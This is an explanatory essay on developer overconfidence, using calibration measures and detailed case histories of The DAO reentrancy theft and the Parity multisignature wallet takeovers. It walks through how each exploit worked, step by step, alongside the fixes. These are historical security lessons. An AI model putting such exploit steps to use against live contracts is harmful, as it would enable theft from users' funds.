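# Overconfidence about one's own code: what failed, heavily funded software launches show

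## What it means to be overconfident about code

Overconfidence means being more certain of a belief than one's record of being right on such matters supports. Anyone who releases software runs this risk, because nobody can fully check beforehand that a program works, that it is safe, and that people will be able to use it. Most of the time a mistaken belief does little harm, because users complain and the developer releases a corrected version within days. The harm can be greater when a program controls a great deal of money, or when millions of people need it to work on a fixed date. Since 2013 developers, officials and investors have several times declared such software secure or ready shortly before it failed, with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

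### Measuring confidence against results

Psychologists judge confidence by comparing it with outcomes. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a paper on how people estimate probabilities, defines calibration in the usual way, as the degree to which stated probabilities match relative frequencies. If a well-calibrated person calls many things 90% likely, about 90% of them happen.

Suppose a developer ships ten releases, calls each one "95% safe", and three of them fail. If the 95% claim were accurate, ten releases would produce an average of half a failure. The standard measure of overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share that turned out right, which here is 0.95 − 0.70, or 25 percentage points. Bad luck is a weak explanation, because if each release had an independent 5% chance of failing, three or more of the ten would fail only about 1 time in 87. At least one would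 fail 40% of the time, so a single failure would have been weak evidence of overconfidence.

The Brier score puts a whole record into one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a safe release counts as 1 and a failed one as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If a developer gives each of ten releases a 95% chance of working and three fail, each of the seven sound releases adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the sum, and each of the three failures adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The total is 2.725, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.2725. Saying "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, which is better, and saying "70%" would have scored 0.21. The difference between 0.2725 and 0.21 is 0.0625, the square of the 0.25 gap between the 95% forecast and the 70% success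 rate. This is the part of the score due to miscalibration. The remaining 0.21 arises because some releases failed and the developer had no way of saying which.

The score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare disasters. After ten clean releases, a developer who said "99%" and one who said "99.9%" both score almost zero. But if a failure would empty a program that holds $100 million, the first figure implies an expected loss of $1 million and the second $100,000. It would take at least hundreds of comparable releases to show which developer was right, and few teams have that many.

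The word "overconfidence" also covers several different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates overestimation (thinking one's performance was better than it was), overplacement (wrongly thinking one did better than others) and overprecision (being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate). Overprecision is the most persistent. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer to a numerical question, the range contains it less than half the time. On a yes-or-no question such as "is this release safe?", overestimation and overprecision are the same error, and this is the error of a developer who is overconfident about code. Overplacement is separate, because a team may be right that its code is better than its rivals' and still lose everything held in it.

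Securing a program against thieves is a hard task, and Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones.

### Three judgements that people confuse

"The code is good" can mean that it works in the cases its developer tested, that it resists an attacker, or that the service is ready for its users. Each claim needs different evidence.

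Suppose a program holds customers' savings, with one function for deposits and another for withdrawals. The developer writes a unit test, a small automatic check of one function with made-up data: Alice deposits ten coins, withdraws ten coins, and her balance returns to zero. If the test passes, it is good evidence that the program works for customers who behave as Alice does. *Smart contract security*, the Ethereum project's developer guide, calls unit testing "minimally effective" for security when developers rely on it alone, since the tests check only the cases their writers thought of.

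A developer who says a program can resist attack is making a claim about everything anyone could do to it, including things no honest customer would try. If the developer forgot to check who is asking for the money, a stranger can withdraw Alice's coins, and every test in which Alice withdraws her own money will still pass. ConsenSys, in *The smart contract security mindset*, tells Ethereum developers to expect strangers to call their public functions maliciously and in any order. Ten public functions allow 100,000 sequences of five calls, not counting the amounts an attacker could choose.

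*Smart contracts beyond the age of innocence*, an essay on the security blog Bentham's Gaze, points to Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. So a program can be written precisely and still behave in ways its programmer did not foresee. It is still possible to prove things about particular programs. Formal verification, for example, uses a computer-checked proof to show that a program meets a written specification. But the proof covers only what the specification states. If nobody wrote down that only Alice may withdraw Alice's coins, the proof can succeed even though the program lets someone else withdraw them.

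A service is ready to launch if, on the first day, it can carry the load, the systems it depends on respond, and ordinary people can finish what they came to do. A program with no exploitable flaw can fail on all of this. At the end of 2017, Ethereum could process only about 15 transactions a second, and a game called CryptoKitties slowed all of them down by becoming popular, without any attack.

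Developers do conflate these claims. *Exploring Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers*, a 2022 interview study, found that some developers regard functional correctness as a form of security. The two do overlap, since a function that pays the wrong person is both incorrect and insecure. But evidence for one claim does not establish the others. A thousand passing tests of honest behaviour provide little evidence that a program can resist theft, and a program that no thief can rob may still fail under its first hundred thousand users.

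### Programs that hold money

Most of the large losses have happened on blockchains. A blockchain is a list of transactions copied across many computers. No user can alter an entry without the agreement of a majority of the network, and no bank can cancel a payment. Bitcoin, which began in 2009, uses a blockchain to record payments in its own currency. Ethereum, which began in 2015, has a currency called ether, and its blockchain stores programs as well as payments.

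These programs are smart contracts, which hold and move money by the rules in their code. Anyone can call a contract, meaning run it, by sending it a transaction. *Maintenance-Related Concerns for Post-deployed Ethereum Smart Contract Development* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2020) explains that contracts are "immutable", meaning nobody, not even the creator, can modify them after deployment, and that everyone can see a contract's compiled code, balance and past calls.

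Developers can partly get around the immutability of deployed code. Commonly, a "proxy" contract holds the money and records but runs code from a second contract, and the developers can change which contract it uses. This lets them replace faulty code, but each replacement puts new code in control of money the proxy already holds, and users must trust whoever can make the change.

Smart contracts are a harsh test of a programmer's confidence. An attacker needs no password or inside help, and can read the compiled code and rehearse the attack on a private copy. An exploit is the use of a flaw to make software do what its makers did not intend. Someone who breaks into a company's website usually gets data and must still turn it into cash, whereas exploiting a smart contract yields currency directly. The Ethereum guide describes stolen assets as very difficult to track and mostly irrecoverable.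 Smart contracts are also unusually good material for studying overconfidence, because the public ledger shows exactly how much was stolen, so developers who claimed their code was safe cannot play down the loss.

Developers commonly have outsiders check their code through audits and bug bounties. An audit is a paid review by a security firm, covering an agreed scope, one version of the code and a fixed period. The Ethereum guide warns against treating audits as a "silver bullet" because auditors will not catch every bug, and says audits are mainly useful as a further round of review after the developers' own testing. A bug bounty is a standing reward for outsiders who report a flaw instead of exploiting it. One hacker, for example, collected a large payment for reporting a flaw in Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, that would have let an attacker create unlimited ether. But a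 $50,000 reward is unlikely to persuade someone who could steal $100 million, so the guide suggests setting the reward in proportion to the money a flaw would expose.

Projects that sold digital tokens often raised money before they had built their software. In a token sale, or initial coin offering (ICO), a project sells tokens to the public, usually with the promise that buyers can later spend them on the finished service. These sales boomed between 2016 and 2018. Sablik (2019), in *Corporate Crypto Crowdfunding*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, put the worldwide total for 2017 and 2018 at more than $27 billion. Le Moign (2018), in *French ICOs*, a study for France's financial markets regulator, counted 17 sales of over $100 million each, which together brought in 40% of all the money raised. Le Moign also cites a sample of 110 projects in which the accountants Ernst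 & Young found that 84% were still at the idea stage, so their buyers were judging code that had not been written.

### Belief, marketing and the choice of cases

People who sell tokens earn more when buyers feel safe, so their claim that "our code is secure" is an advertisement as well as an opinion. A founder who never meant to build the product was lying rather than overconfident. Sablik reports an estimate by the advisory firm Satis Group that nearly 80% of ICOs were scams, though these took only about 11% of the money.

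Economists who study chief executives have the same difficulty and deal with it by looking at conduct. In *Behavioral CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2015) note that executives receive much of their pay as options to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Since their jobs and wealth already depend on the company, cautious executives should cash in these options early. Malmendier and Tate class executives as overconfident if they hold their options until the final year even though the shares stood at least 40% above the fixed price when that year began. They do not infer overconfidence from a disaster alone, even one as large as the merger of AOL and Time Warner, which led to a $54 billion write-down.

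What people do is better evidence of overconfidence than what they say, but it is not proof. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2022) compared the option measure with detailed personality assessments of executives and found that it correlated with traits typical of overconfident people, but also with lower ability.

A confident statement about software should therefore count as evidence of belief only when the developers' conduct agrees with it. Developers act as if the danger is small when they leave money in a program, especially their own, or postpone fixing a flaw they know about. But a team may also postpone a fix because it is expensive, or because publishing it would reveal the flaw to thieves.

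Founders may well come to believe their own advertising too. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) reports an experiment in which 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by persuading others that they had done well. Before any persuading, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and the payment scheme rewarded honest answers. Since half of all participants must be in the top two, a calibrated group would average 50%. Those who expected to persuade averaged 62.0% and the others 57.8%. The gap is small, and it loses statistical significance without one unusually modest participant, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. If expecting to spend a few minutes persuading people can raise confidence, months of promoting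 a token might raise it more, though nobody has run that experiment.

Hindsight can also distort accounts of failure. Collins notes in *Overconfidence* that people who blame someone's failure on overconfidence have rarely assessed it beforehand. To guard against this, the six cases here all meet three conditions: the project was heavily funded, its makers or backers publicly expressed confidence before the failure, and investigators or the developers themselves documented the cause.

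Two of the six cases concern whether the software was ready. HealthCare.gov was the US government's website for buying health insurance, and EOS was a new blockchain funded by a token sale. The other four concern what strangers could do to code that held money: The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract; the wallets of the software company Parity; Nomad, a "bridge" for moving tokens between blockchains; and Balancer, a set of contracts for trading tokens. Because all six went wrong, they can show how misplaced confidence in code arises and survives warnings, but not how common it is.

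## The DAO, 2016: warnings answered with reassurance

The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization") was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Anyone could buy its tokens with ether, and token holders would vote on which projects to finance, with code replacing the fund's managers. Between 30 April and 28 May 2016 it sold about 1.15 billion tokens for about 12 million ether, worth some $150 million, then the largest crowdfunding in history. On 12 June Stephan Tual, chief operating officer of Slock.it, the company that wrote the code, announced that none of the money was at risk. On 17 June a thief began to empty the fund.

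### How a token sale grew into a fund

Slock.it, a German startup working on locks that owners could rent out through Ethereum, needed money to grow. Christoph Jentzsch, one of its founders, started with a simple contract for raising that money. But, as he recalls in *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned* (2016), "we could not stop ourselves from giving the token holders more power". First the token holders got a vote on how Slock.it would spend their money. Then they got control of the money itself, which the contract would release only after a vote on a detailed proposal. In the last version the contract became a general fund, and Slock.it would have to apply to it like any other company.

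Each of these changes added code that could move money. A fund needs ways to submit proposals, count votes, pay dividends and let unhappy investors leave, and the thief used the last of these. The DAO had no ordinary withdrawal function, so investors who wanted to leave had to "split" from it. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"*, by three critics of the fund (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016), describes the procedure in detail. An investor opened a special proposal, waited at least seven days, and could then call a function named splitDAO, which moved the investor's share of the ether into a new copy of the fund, a "child DAO". The ether had to stay there for another 27 days, so leaving took at least 34 days. The investor then still had to pass a proposal in the child fund to pay the money out.

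Jentzsch writes that the team purposely kept the code simple, and it did leave out some elaborate voting schemes. But the contract still had to create a copy of itself whenever an investor left, and an attacker could exploit that complexity.

Slock.it published version 1.0 of the code for anyone to use. Several people put copies on Ethereum, and the community chose one at random to be The DAO, so nobody was clearly in charge of it. CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) described a fund with no leader and no formal security team. By Jentzsch's account, the sale raised ten times what anyone had expected, so any precautions taken beforehand had been planned for a much smaller fund.

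### Why people trusted the code

The fund's promoters wrote publicly, "We are assuming that the base contract is secure," and cited "community verification" and a private audit as justification, according to Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016).

The auditor was Deja vu Security, which Slock.it called one of the world's leading firms in the field. Slock.it said the review had taken five days and left no stone unturned. Its announcement said the firm had reviewed the "generic DAO framework", the template from which anyone could launch a fund. The only report Slock.it linked to was three pages long. When investors asked for more after the theft, Deja vu's chief executive, Adam Cecchetti, replied that the firm did not discuss a customer's audit without the customer's written consent, and referred them to Slock.it. Slock.it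 published too little to support Techdirt's conclusion that the auditors had "screwed up big-time". Outsiders could not tell whether the auditors had read splitDAO and missed the flaw, or whether Slock.it had asked them to concentrate on something else. For the same reason, the audit should not have reassured investors much before the theft.

Even a good audit would have given little protection for a sum this large. Sergio Lerner, who was building a competing smart contract system, argues that every security team tends to miss certain kinds of problem, and that the number and depth of audits should grow with the money at stake. He notes in *Lessons from the DAO incident* that the Ethereum project had hired three firms, including Deja vu, to check its own platform, but the makers of The DAO did not do the same.

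"Community verification" meant that the code was open and many people had an interest in it. Jentzsch counts about 5,000 members in the project's chat group, and Tual spoke afterwards of "thousands of pairs of eyes". Many people could read the contract, but that gives little indication of how many did, and even less of how many looked for a way to rob it. Investors who bought tokens because they assumed others had checked the code made the community larger without adding any checking.

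The fund's eleven curators included Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's inventor, and Gavin Wood, who wrote the first working version of Ethereum. Their job was to keep a list of the addresses the fund could pay, so that they could block any proposal by a majority to pay itself everything. Any five of them together could change the list. Nobody had appointed them to vouch for the code, but buyers could easily have taken their presence as an endorsement.

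The best reason for confidence was the skill of the people involved. Jentzsch had been Ethereum's lead tester since 2014. Lefteris Karapetsas, Slock.it's lead engineer, had worked on Solidity, the contract's language. Christian Reitwiessner, Solidity's main developer, advised Slock.it. Emin Gün Sirer, a Cornell computer scientist and critic of the fund, wrote that Solidity's designer had reviewed The DAO's code. These developers knew Ethereum as well as anyone did. But Ethereum was less than a year old, and nobody had a record of securing a contract that held $150 million. Lerner compares the investors to passengers trusting their lives to an autopilot that has never flown a real plane.

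The reviewers also had to guess whether the code did what its author intended. On the day of the theft, Sirer complained in *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, a post on his blog Hacking Distributed, that nobody had written an independent specification of what The DAO should do and that the code had hardly any comments.

### The call for a halt

The best-known warning came on 26 May, two days before the sale closed. Dino Mark, the founder of a software wallet company, and his colleagues asked the curators to stop approving proposals until the developers had repaired the fund's rules. One of those colleagues, Vlad Zamfir, was a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation and a curator of The DAO.

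*A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO*, published on Hacking Distributed for general readers, listed seven concerns, nearly all about strategy. Token holders who voted on a proposal could not leave the fund until the vote ended. Those who thought a proposal was bad therefore did better to leave at once than to stay and vote no, so votes would lean towards yes. A large investor could exploit this by voting yes at the last minute, when nobody had time to respond. One investor already held 7.7% of the votes. A small proposal needed a turnout of only 20%, and at that turnout this investor would need allies with little more than 2.3% to carry it. The article also described a "stalking attack", in which someone follows a departing investor into the child fund, buys a majority of its tokens and blocks the way out until the victim pays a ransom.

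These were real defects, and Slock.it took them seriously. Jentzsch had commented on a draft of the paper, and Slock.it submitted a security proposal to the fund which, according to CoinJournal, it said would settle "all current governance issues". Slock.it wrote in *DAO.Security* (2016) that it had first meant to include a bug bounty and several outside audits, but that the community had been "loud and clear" that it saw no need for anything so complex and costly. Slock.it agreed, and offered one full-time expert for a year at 8,000 ether. At the proposal's price of $12 per ether, that was $96,000, or about 0.07% of the fund.

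The investors' refusal to spend a tiny fraction of the fund on looking for flaws suggests that they believed in the code and weren't just promoting it. They would hardly have refused if they had suspected that a flaw could cost them everything. For Slock.it the evidence is mixed. It wanted more checks than its customers would pay for, but it also stood to earn the fee, and it dropped the audits without resisting. The four code changes it promised in the proposal dealt with what it called "social" attacks.

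None of the seven concerns was the flaw that the thief used. Mark and colleagues described splitDAO accurately, but they asked how people might abuse the rules around it, not whether the function paid out correctly. The moratorium alone would not have prevented the theft, because they wanted the curators to stop approving payments to outside projects, and an investor who split needed no such approval. It might have helped indirectly, by giving the developers a reason to go through the code again. Their proposed remedy, a function for instant withdrawals, would have needed the same care as splitDAO, because this flaw tends to occur in functions that send ether to whoever asks for it.

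### How reentrancy works

The flaw is called reentrancy, though at the time it was known as the "recursive call" bug. Sending ether to a contract can also run that contract's code, and the sender's code pauses until the recipient's code finishes. So when a contract pays a stranger's contract, the stranger's code can call the paying contract again while its code is still unfinished.

On 9 June Peter Vessenes, who ran a body called the Blockchain Foundation, published a blog post with a short example, which BokkyPooBah, a contributor to a question-and-answer site for Ethereum programmers, later reproduced. It has a withdrawal function with three steps:

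1. Look up the caller's balance.
2. Send the caller that amount.
3. Set the caller's balance to zero.

A thief can exploit this sequence, although it seems as natural as a shopkeeper handing over goods before crossing out the order. If the caller is a contract the thief wrote, it can respond to the payment in step 2 by requesting another withdrawal. Step 3 has not happened yet, so the paying contract finds the balance unchanged and pays again.

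Suppose the contract holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to the thief and 90 to other people.

| Request | Thief's recorded balance | Ether paid | Ether left in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| … | 10 | 10 | … |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

After the tenth payment, the thief's contract stops requesting withdrawals. The ten unfinished withdrawals then resume, the last one first, and each sets the thief's balance to zero. The thief deposited 10 ether and leaves with 100, but the records look the same as they would after a single honest withdrawal. A unit test of an honest withdrawal would pass despite the flaw.

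Swapping steps 2 and 3 fixes the flaw. If the contract sets the balance to zero before it pays, the second request has nothing to withdraw. Ethereum Contract Security Techniques and Tips' *Known Attacks*, a guide for developers, gives this corrected version. It also warns that when a function calls an untrusted contract, any other function that uses that function can be open to the same attack, so programmers must treat both as untrusted.

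Programmers could also limit the damage by how they sent ether. Every computation on Ethereum uses "gas", which the user pays for. Solidity's basic command for sending ether passes the recipient only 2,300 units of gas, too little to call anything else. The more general command, "call", passes on all remaining gas unless the programmer sets a limit. Lerner points to a line in The DAO's code that paid a recipient using "call" without a gas limit.

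Lerner says that people had known of the bug since 2014, but names no document from that year. Sirer wrote that the security firm Least Authority had identified it in an audit of Ethereum's virtual machine, which runs contracts. Not everyone who wrote contracts knew about such problems. On 10 June 2016, Reitwiessner admitted in the post *Smart contract security* on the Ethereum project's blog that some patterns once regarded as best practice had turned out to be the opposite.

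Vessenes had got the idea from a remark on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by a user called chriseth. This was Reitwiessner, who had designed the language and, according to Sirer, had reviewed The DAO. He had described the attack in public only days before someone used it on The DAO.

Vessenes warned that any contract that kept track of users' balances could probably be emptied unless its author had been "very, very careful". The warning applied to The DAO, which kept track of users' balances, although he did not single it out.

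### "No DAO funds at risk"

The warning reached The DAO within three days. Developers of Maker, another Ethereum project, read Vessenes's post, tried the attack on their own contract and found that it worked. Their report led a member of The DAO's forum, who used the name eththrowa, to find the same mistake in The DAO. According to eththrowa, someone due a dividend could collect it many times by calling the contract recursively.

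Tual answered on 12 June in a post headed "No DAO funds at risk following the Ethereum smart contract 'recursive call' bug discovery". Slock.it had already patched the framework and urged The DAO to adopt the new version, but, as CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions* reports, the company also said that other factors kept anyone from exploiting the flaw in The DAO itself. The argument went roughly like this:

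1. The mistake is in the function that pays dividends.
2. That function can pay out only what is in the dividend account.
3. The DAO has not yet earned any dividends, so the account is empty.
4. Therefore none of the fund's money is at risk.

The first three statements were true, but the fourth does not follow from them. A payment function can do damage without overpaying, because a payment on Ethereum, even one of zero ether, lets the recipient run code.

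When an investor left the fund, the splitDAO function sent that investor's share of the ether to the child fund, then called the dividend function to pay any dividends owed, and only then reduced the investor's balance to zero. The empty dividend account offered no protection, because even a payment of zero ran the recipient's code. The thief's contract called splitDAO, and The DAO sent the contract's share to the child fund. The dividend payment of zero then ran the thief's code, which called splitDAO again. Because the balance had not changed, The DAO sent the same share a second time, and the cycle repeated.

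Tual asked how much the faulty function could give away, but he should also have asked which other functions called it and what state they were in when they did. Searching the code for every call to the dividend function would have led him to splitDAO. The evidence on 12 June supported a much narrower statement, such as "nobody can steal dividends today, and we are still checking whether the same mistake affects anything else".

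Tual also drew the wrong lesson from the report. ForkLog quotes him thanking eththrowa for showing once again that open development leads to "rapid identification, isolation and resolution" of vulnerabilities. This was partly fair, since an outsider had found a bug and told the developers about it. But the audit and the thousands of readers had missed that bug, which was evidence that they might have missed others.

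An example with invented figures shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that the earlier review was thorough and would have caught 95% of mistakes of this kind, and sees a 20% chance that it was superficial and would have caught only 10%. An outsider then finds one that the review missed. A thorough review would miss it 5% of the time and a superficial one 90% of the time, so the two explanations now have weights of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. The probability that the review was thorough has fallen from 80% to 0.04 ÷ 0.22, or about 18%. A single missed bug should have removed most of the developers' confidence in the review, at least on reentrancy.

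Lerner has often met the same reaction when handling security audit reports. Developers reply that the conditions for the attack never arise, or that it would be too difficult. He thinks they misjudge the difficulty, because an attacker weighs the work against the reward and the developers do not know what the attacker can do. Lerner also points out that harmless code can become dangerous when other code around it changes, though The DAO was vulnerable without any such change.

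No published warning before 17 June described the exact attack. Mark and colleagues had studied the function the thief exploited but found other faults in it. Vessenes had explained the technique the thief used but had not applied it to The DAO. Eththrowa came closest, applying the technique to The DAO's dividend function but not to the function that called it. Someone other than the thief may have privately worked out the full attack.

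This matters for judging the makers, because later accounts tend to merge the warnings. Sirer's post on the day of the theft began by calling it the nightmare that people calling for a moratorium had worried about, but their worry was about losses from voting and bargaining. Vinay Gupta, who had once coordinated Ethereum's releases, said that "we all knew" the contract had not had enough scrutiny for the sum it held. He said so after the theft, so his statement is weaker evidence than the dated warnings. The case against Tual does not need hindsight. By 12 June he had a general warning that contracts like his were probably vulnerable and a confirmed example in his own code, and he responded with a statement about the whole fund after ruling out one route of attack.

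### The theft and the fork

The thief was probably at work before Tual published his post. Nobody could call splitDAO until a split proposal had been open for seven days, so the proposal the thief used must have been open by 10 June.

On 17 June about 3.6 million ether left the fund within a few hours. WithSecure (2016), a security company, valued the loss at about $53 million, but the figure depends on which ether price is used. Gerard, in *The DAO*, a chapter from a book hostile to cryptocurrencies, reports that the news pushed the price down from $21.50 to $15. The coins were worth about $78 million at the first price and $55 million at the second.

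The developers had published a fix days before the theft, but nobody could change the deployed contract, and moving the fund to new code needed the agreement of its token holders, of whom CoinDesk counted 23,000. Gerard puts the time needed at two weeks. WithSecure is therefore a little unfair in writing that the developers were postponing the fix when the theft happened. Hacking Distributed's *Smart Contract Escape Hatches* (2016) explains that nobody could stop the theft once it had started. The attack needed many calls to splitDAO, so a switch to disable that one function would have saved much of the money, but the developers had not built one. Investors could leave only by moving into a child fund that ran the same code, where a thief could follow and rob them again.

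The design did help the victims in one way. It held the stolen ether in a child fund for 27 days, until 14 July, which gave the rest of Ethereum time to argue about what to do. The Ethereum Foundation backed a "soft fork" in its notice of 17 June, *Critical Update Re DAO Vulnerability* (2016), where it also told developers to avoid putting more than about $10 million into one contract. Under the soft fork, the operators of the network's computers would refuse any transaction that touched the stolen ether. On 28 June Sirer and two co-authors showed that this plan had a flaw. An attacker could flood the network with long computations that touched the stolen ether only at the end, so the operators would do all the work and then have to discard the result. The repair, which its designers had prepared in a hurry while the whole network watched, would have opened a new way to attack Ethereum itself.

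The community then chose a "hard fork", a rule change that every operator had to adopt or else end up on a separate chain. It took effect on 20 July and gave the investors their ether back. Some users rejected it on principle, because nobody was supposed to be able to rewrite a blockchain, and carried on with the old chain as Ethereum Classic. Gerard stresses that several leading figures at the Ethereum Foundation had a stake in the rescue because they were curators of The DAO or had invested heavily in it.

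Someone claiming to be the thief wrote an anonymous letter arguing that no theft had taken place. The writer said they had found a "feature" of the code that rewarded splitting with additional ether, and had rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether by using it. Nobody has shown that the letter is genuine, and it may have been a joke. But its argument was awkward for a project whose promoters had said that "code is law", and which had no written specification to show that the code was wrong.

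### How the makers explained it

Tual called the bug "unthinkable". Peter Borah, an Ethereum developer, replied that, as any programmer knows, bugs are "inevitable". Vessenes had said much the same about this bug a week before the theft.

Slock.it concluded that the attack had been possible only because of a design pattern used in contracts all over Ethereum (CoinJournal, *Slock.It Says 'The DAO's Journey is Over'*). This explanation has some merit. Two days after the theft, Buterin (2016), in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*, listed The DAO alongside a Maker token with the same fault. Sirer also blamed the language, Solidity, in which a line that looks like an ordinary payment can set off a chain of hidden calls. He doubted that anyone could write such a contract safely if Solidity's own designer could not. A month later he examined a token contract of only 31 lines. Its author had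 included checks against misuse at the start of each function, but the contract was still open to reentrancy (Hacking Distributed, *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts*, 2016).

If even experts could not reliably see this mistake, Slock.it's programmers deserve less blame for making it, but the company's confidence is harder to excuse. It had reason to expect the mistake in its own code, and by 12 June it knew that the code had contained it at least once.

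Jentzsch began his history of the project, in August 2016, by writing that some things "one can only learn through experience, either one's own, or that of others". Slock.it could have learned from Maker's developers, who had tested the warning by attacking their own contract, but nobody at Slock.it seems to have tried the same on splitDAO.

In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment markets, concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, a category that includes company shares. It brought no charges but warned that anyone selling tokens through a "virtual" organisation could be subject to securities laws (SEC, 2017).

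Sirer looked back on the theft in Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026). He recalls opening champagne with Buterin on the day of the fork. He defends the fork on the grounds that all ether was then worth only about $1.5 billion and the thief held enough of it to destabilise the system. Ethereum Classic, the chain that did not reverse the theft, is now worth far less than 1% of Ethereum. Sirer believes that the episode forced the industry to mature but that the industry has not learned every lesson, and he would like to see someone build such a fund again.

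## Parity's wallets, 2017: a repair that carried a second flaw

Parity Technologies looked like a safer maker of contracts than the young startup behind The DAO. Its founder, Gavin Wood, was an Ethereum pioneer and had been one of The DAO's curators. Its main product, the Parity client, was the second most popular program for connecting to the Ethereum network. In *Ethereum Fund Recovery Protocol (EFRP)*, people who later lost money in Parity's wallets recall that this client kept the network running when attackers flooded it with spam and Geth, the most popular program, struggled. They sum up users' reasoning as "Parity = Gavin Wood = safe". In 2017 the wallets Parity offered alongside its client failed twice in four months.

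### Hundreds of wallets, one library

A multisignature wallet is a contract that pays out only when enough of its owners approve, for example any two of three company directors. A thief who steals one key can't take the money, and the owners can still reach it if they lose one. This made such wallets popular with companies, and many projects kept the proceeds of their token sales in them.

Ethereum charges for storing code, so Parity put the rules for approving payments and changing owners in a single library contract that all its customers' wallets shared. Each wallet was a small proxy contract that held the ether and the list of owners. It used a command called "delegatecall" to run the library's code on its own records.

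If a wallet received a request that matched none of its own functions, it forwarded the request to the library. The library's address was part of each wallet's code, so nobody could point an existing wallet at a different library.

### The July theft

The library's set-up function, initWallet, recorded who owned a new wallet. Parity meant it to run once, when a customer created the wallet, but did nothing to stop anyone from running it again. On 19 July 2017 a thief did so in four steps:

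1. The thief sent a victim's wallet a request to run initWallet, naming the thief as owner.
2. The wallet had no function of that name, so it forwarded the request to the library.
3. The library's code ran on the wallet's own records and replaced the owners with the thief.
4. The thief, now the sole owner, withdrew the money.

The thief took 153,037 ether, worth over $30 million, from three projects that had held token sales: 82,189 from Æternity, 44,055 from Swarm City and 26,793 from Edgeless Casino. The Edgeless theft required two function calls and about 60 cents in fees, according to Hacking Distributed's *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017). A group of volunteers then used the same flaw to empty the remaining vulnerable wallets before the thief could. They took 377,105 ether and $78 million in other tokens, and promised to return everything to the owners.

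The flaw had been in the wallet code since Parity added that code to its repository in December 2016. Hacking Distributed points out that ordinary tests might well have missed it, because initWallet did what its author intended and the only mistake was that strangers could call it. The Register's *$30 million below Parity* (2017) reported a critic's finding that Parity had accepted the original change, about 2,000 lines long, without a security review and with only one person commenting.

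Hacking Distributed's *Parity's Wallet Bug is not Alone* (2017) traced a bug in the multisignature contract of BitGo, another wallet company, to the same root cause as Parity's.

### The repair and its gap

Parity put a corrected library on the blockchain the next day. Its initWallet function now first checked whether the wallet already had an owner, and stopped if it did. This protected every customer's wallet, because each had owners from creation.

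But the library was also a contract with its own records, and nobody had set it up, so its list of owners was empty. Anyone who called initWallet directly on the library, instead of through a wallet, would pass the check and become an owner.

An owner of the library could not take the customers' money, since each wallet kept its own list of owners, but could delete the library by calling another function, "kill". According to Parity's post-mortem, quoted at length in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago*, the function came from an earlier version of the wallet that the Ethereum Foundation's developers, Parity and others had created and audited. Parity changed as little as possible when turning that version into a library. This was sensible, but the earlier version was a standalone wallet, and its owners could destroy only their own contract. In a shared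 library the same function could disable every wallet at once, so the original audit did not cover the code's new use.

Vice reported Parity's statement that the new code had "no formal audit", only internal and community review. *Parity Wallet Hack 2* (mattcondon, 2017) lists the missing audit of the quick repair among the main causes of what followed. An automatic tool might also have caught the problem. HackerNoon later described one whose "pretty simple check" looks for a self-destruct function that a stranger can reach by first changing the contract's records. However, whoever designed the check already knew what had gone wrong, which weakens this evidence.

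Parity reassured its customers without waiting for more review. At 00:26 Central European time on 20 July, it announced that multisignature wallets created after 23:14 the previous evening "are secure". According to mattcondon's timeline, the corrected library went onto the blockchain about 18 hours later. If Parity meant to include future wallets, it was vouching for a contract it had not yet deployed.

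The hurry was understandable, since a thief had just emptied three wallets and customers needed a replacement. Haste explains how the second flaw got in, but not why it remained for another 109 days. For most of that time, Parity had a public suggestion that would have removed the danger if the company had followed it.

### A "convenience enhancement"

In August a contributor called 3esmit commented on Parity's code on GitHub that once Parity deployed the library, "the init function will be open in that contract". 3esmit suggested calling initWallet on the library straight after deploying it, "just to ensure no one will use it".

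Parity could have made itself the library's owner with a single transaction. That would have stopped strangers from claiming ownership, and customers' wallets would have worked as before. Instead Parity treated the suggestion as a "convenience enhancement", in the words of its post-mortem, and planned to include it in a regular update later. According to Coin Bureau, the developers had already written the change but had not released it.

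Releasing an improved library would have protected only wallets created afterwards, because existing wallets had the old library's address fixed in their code. Parity's post-mortem lists the update and the manual call as alternative ways to have avoided the disaster, but only the manual call, made on the library already in use, would have protected existing customers. The developers had scheduled the suggestion as an improvement to their next version, although it concerned a contract on which their customers' money already depended.

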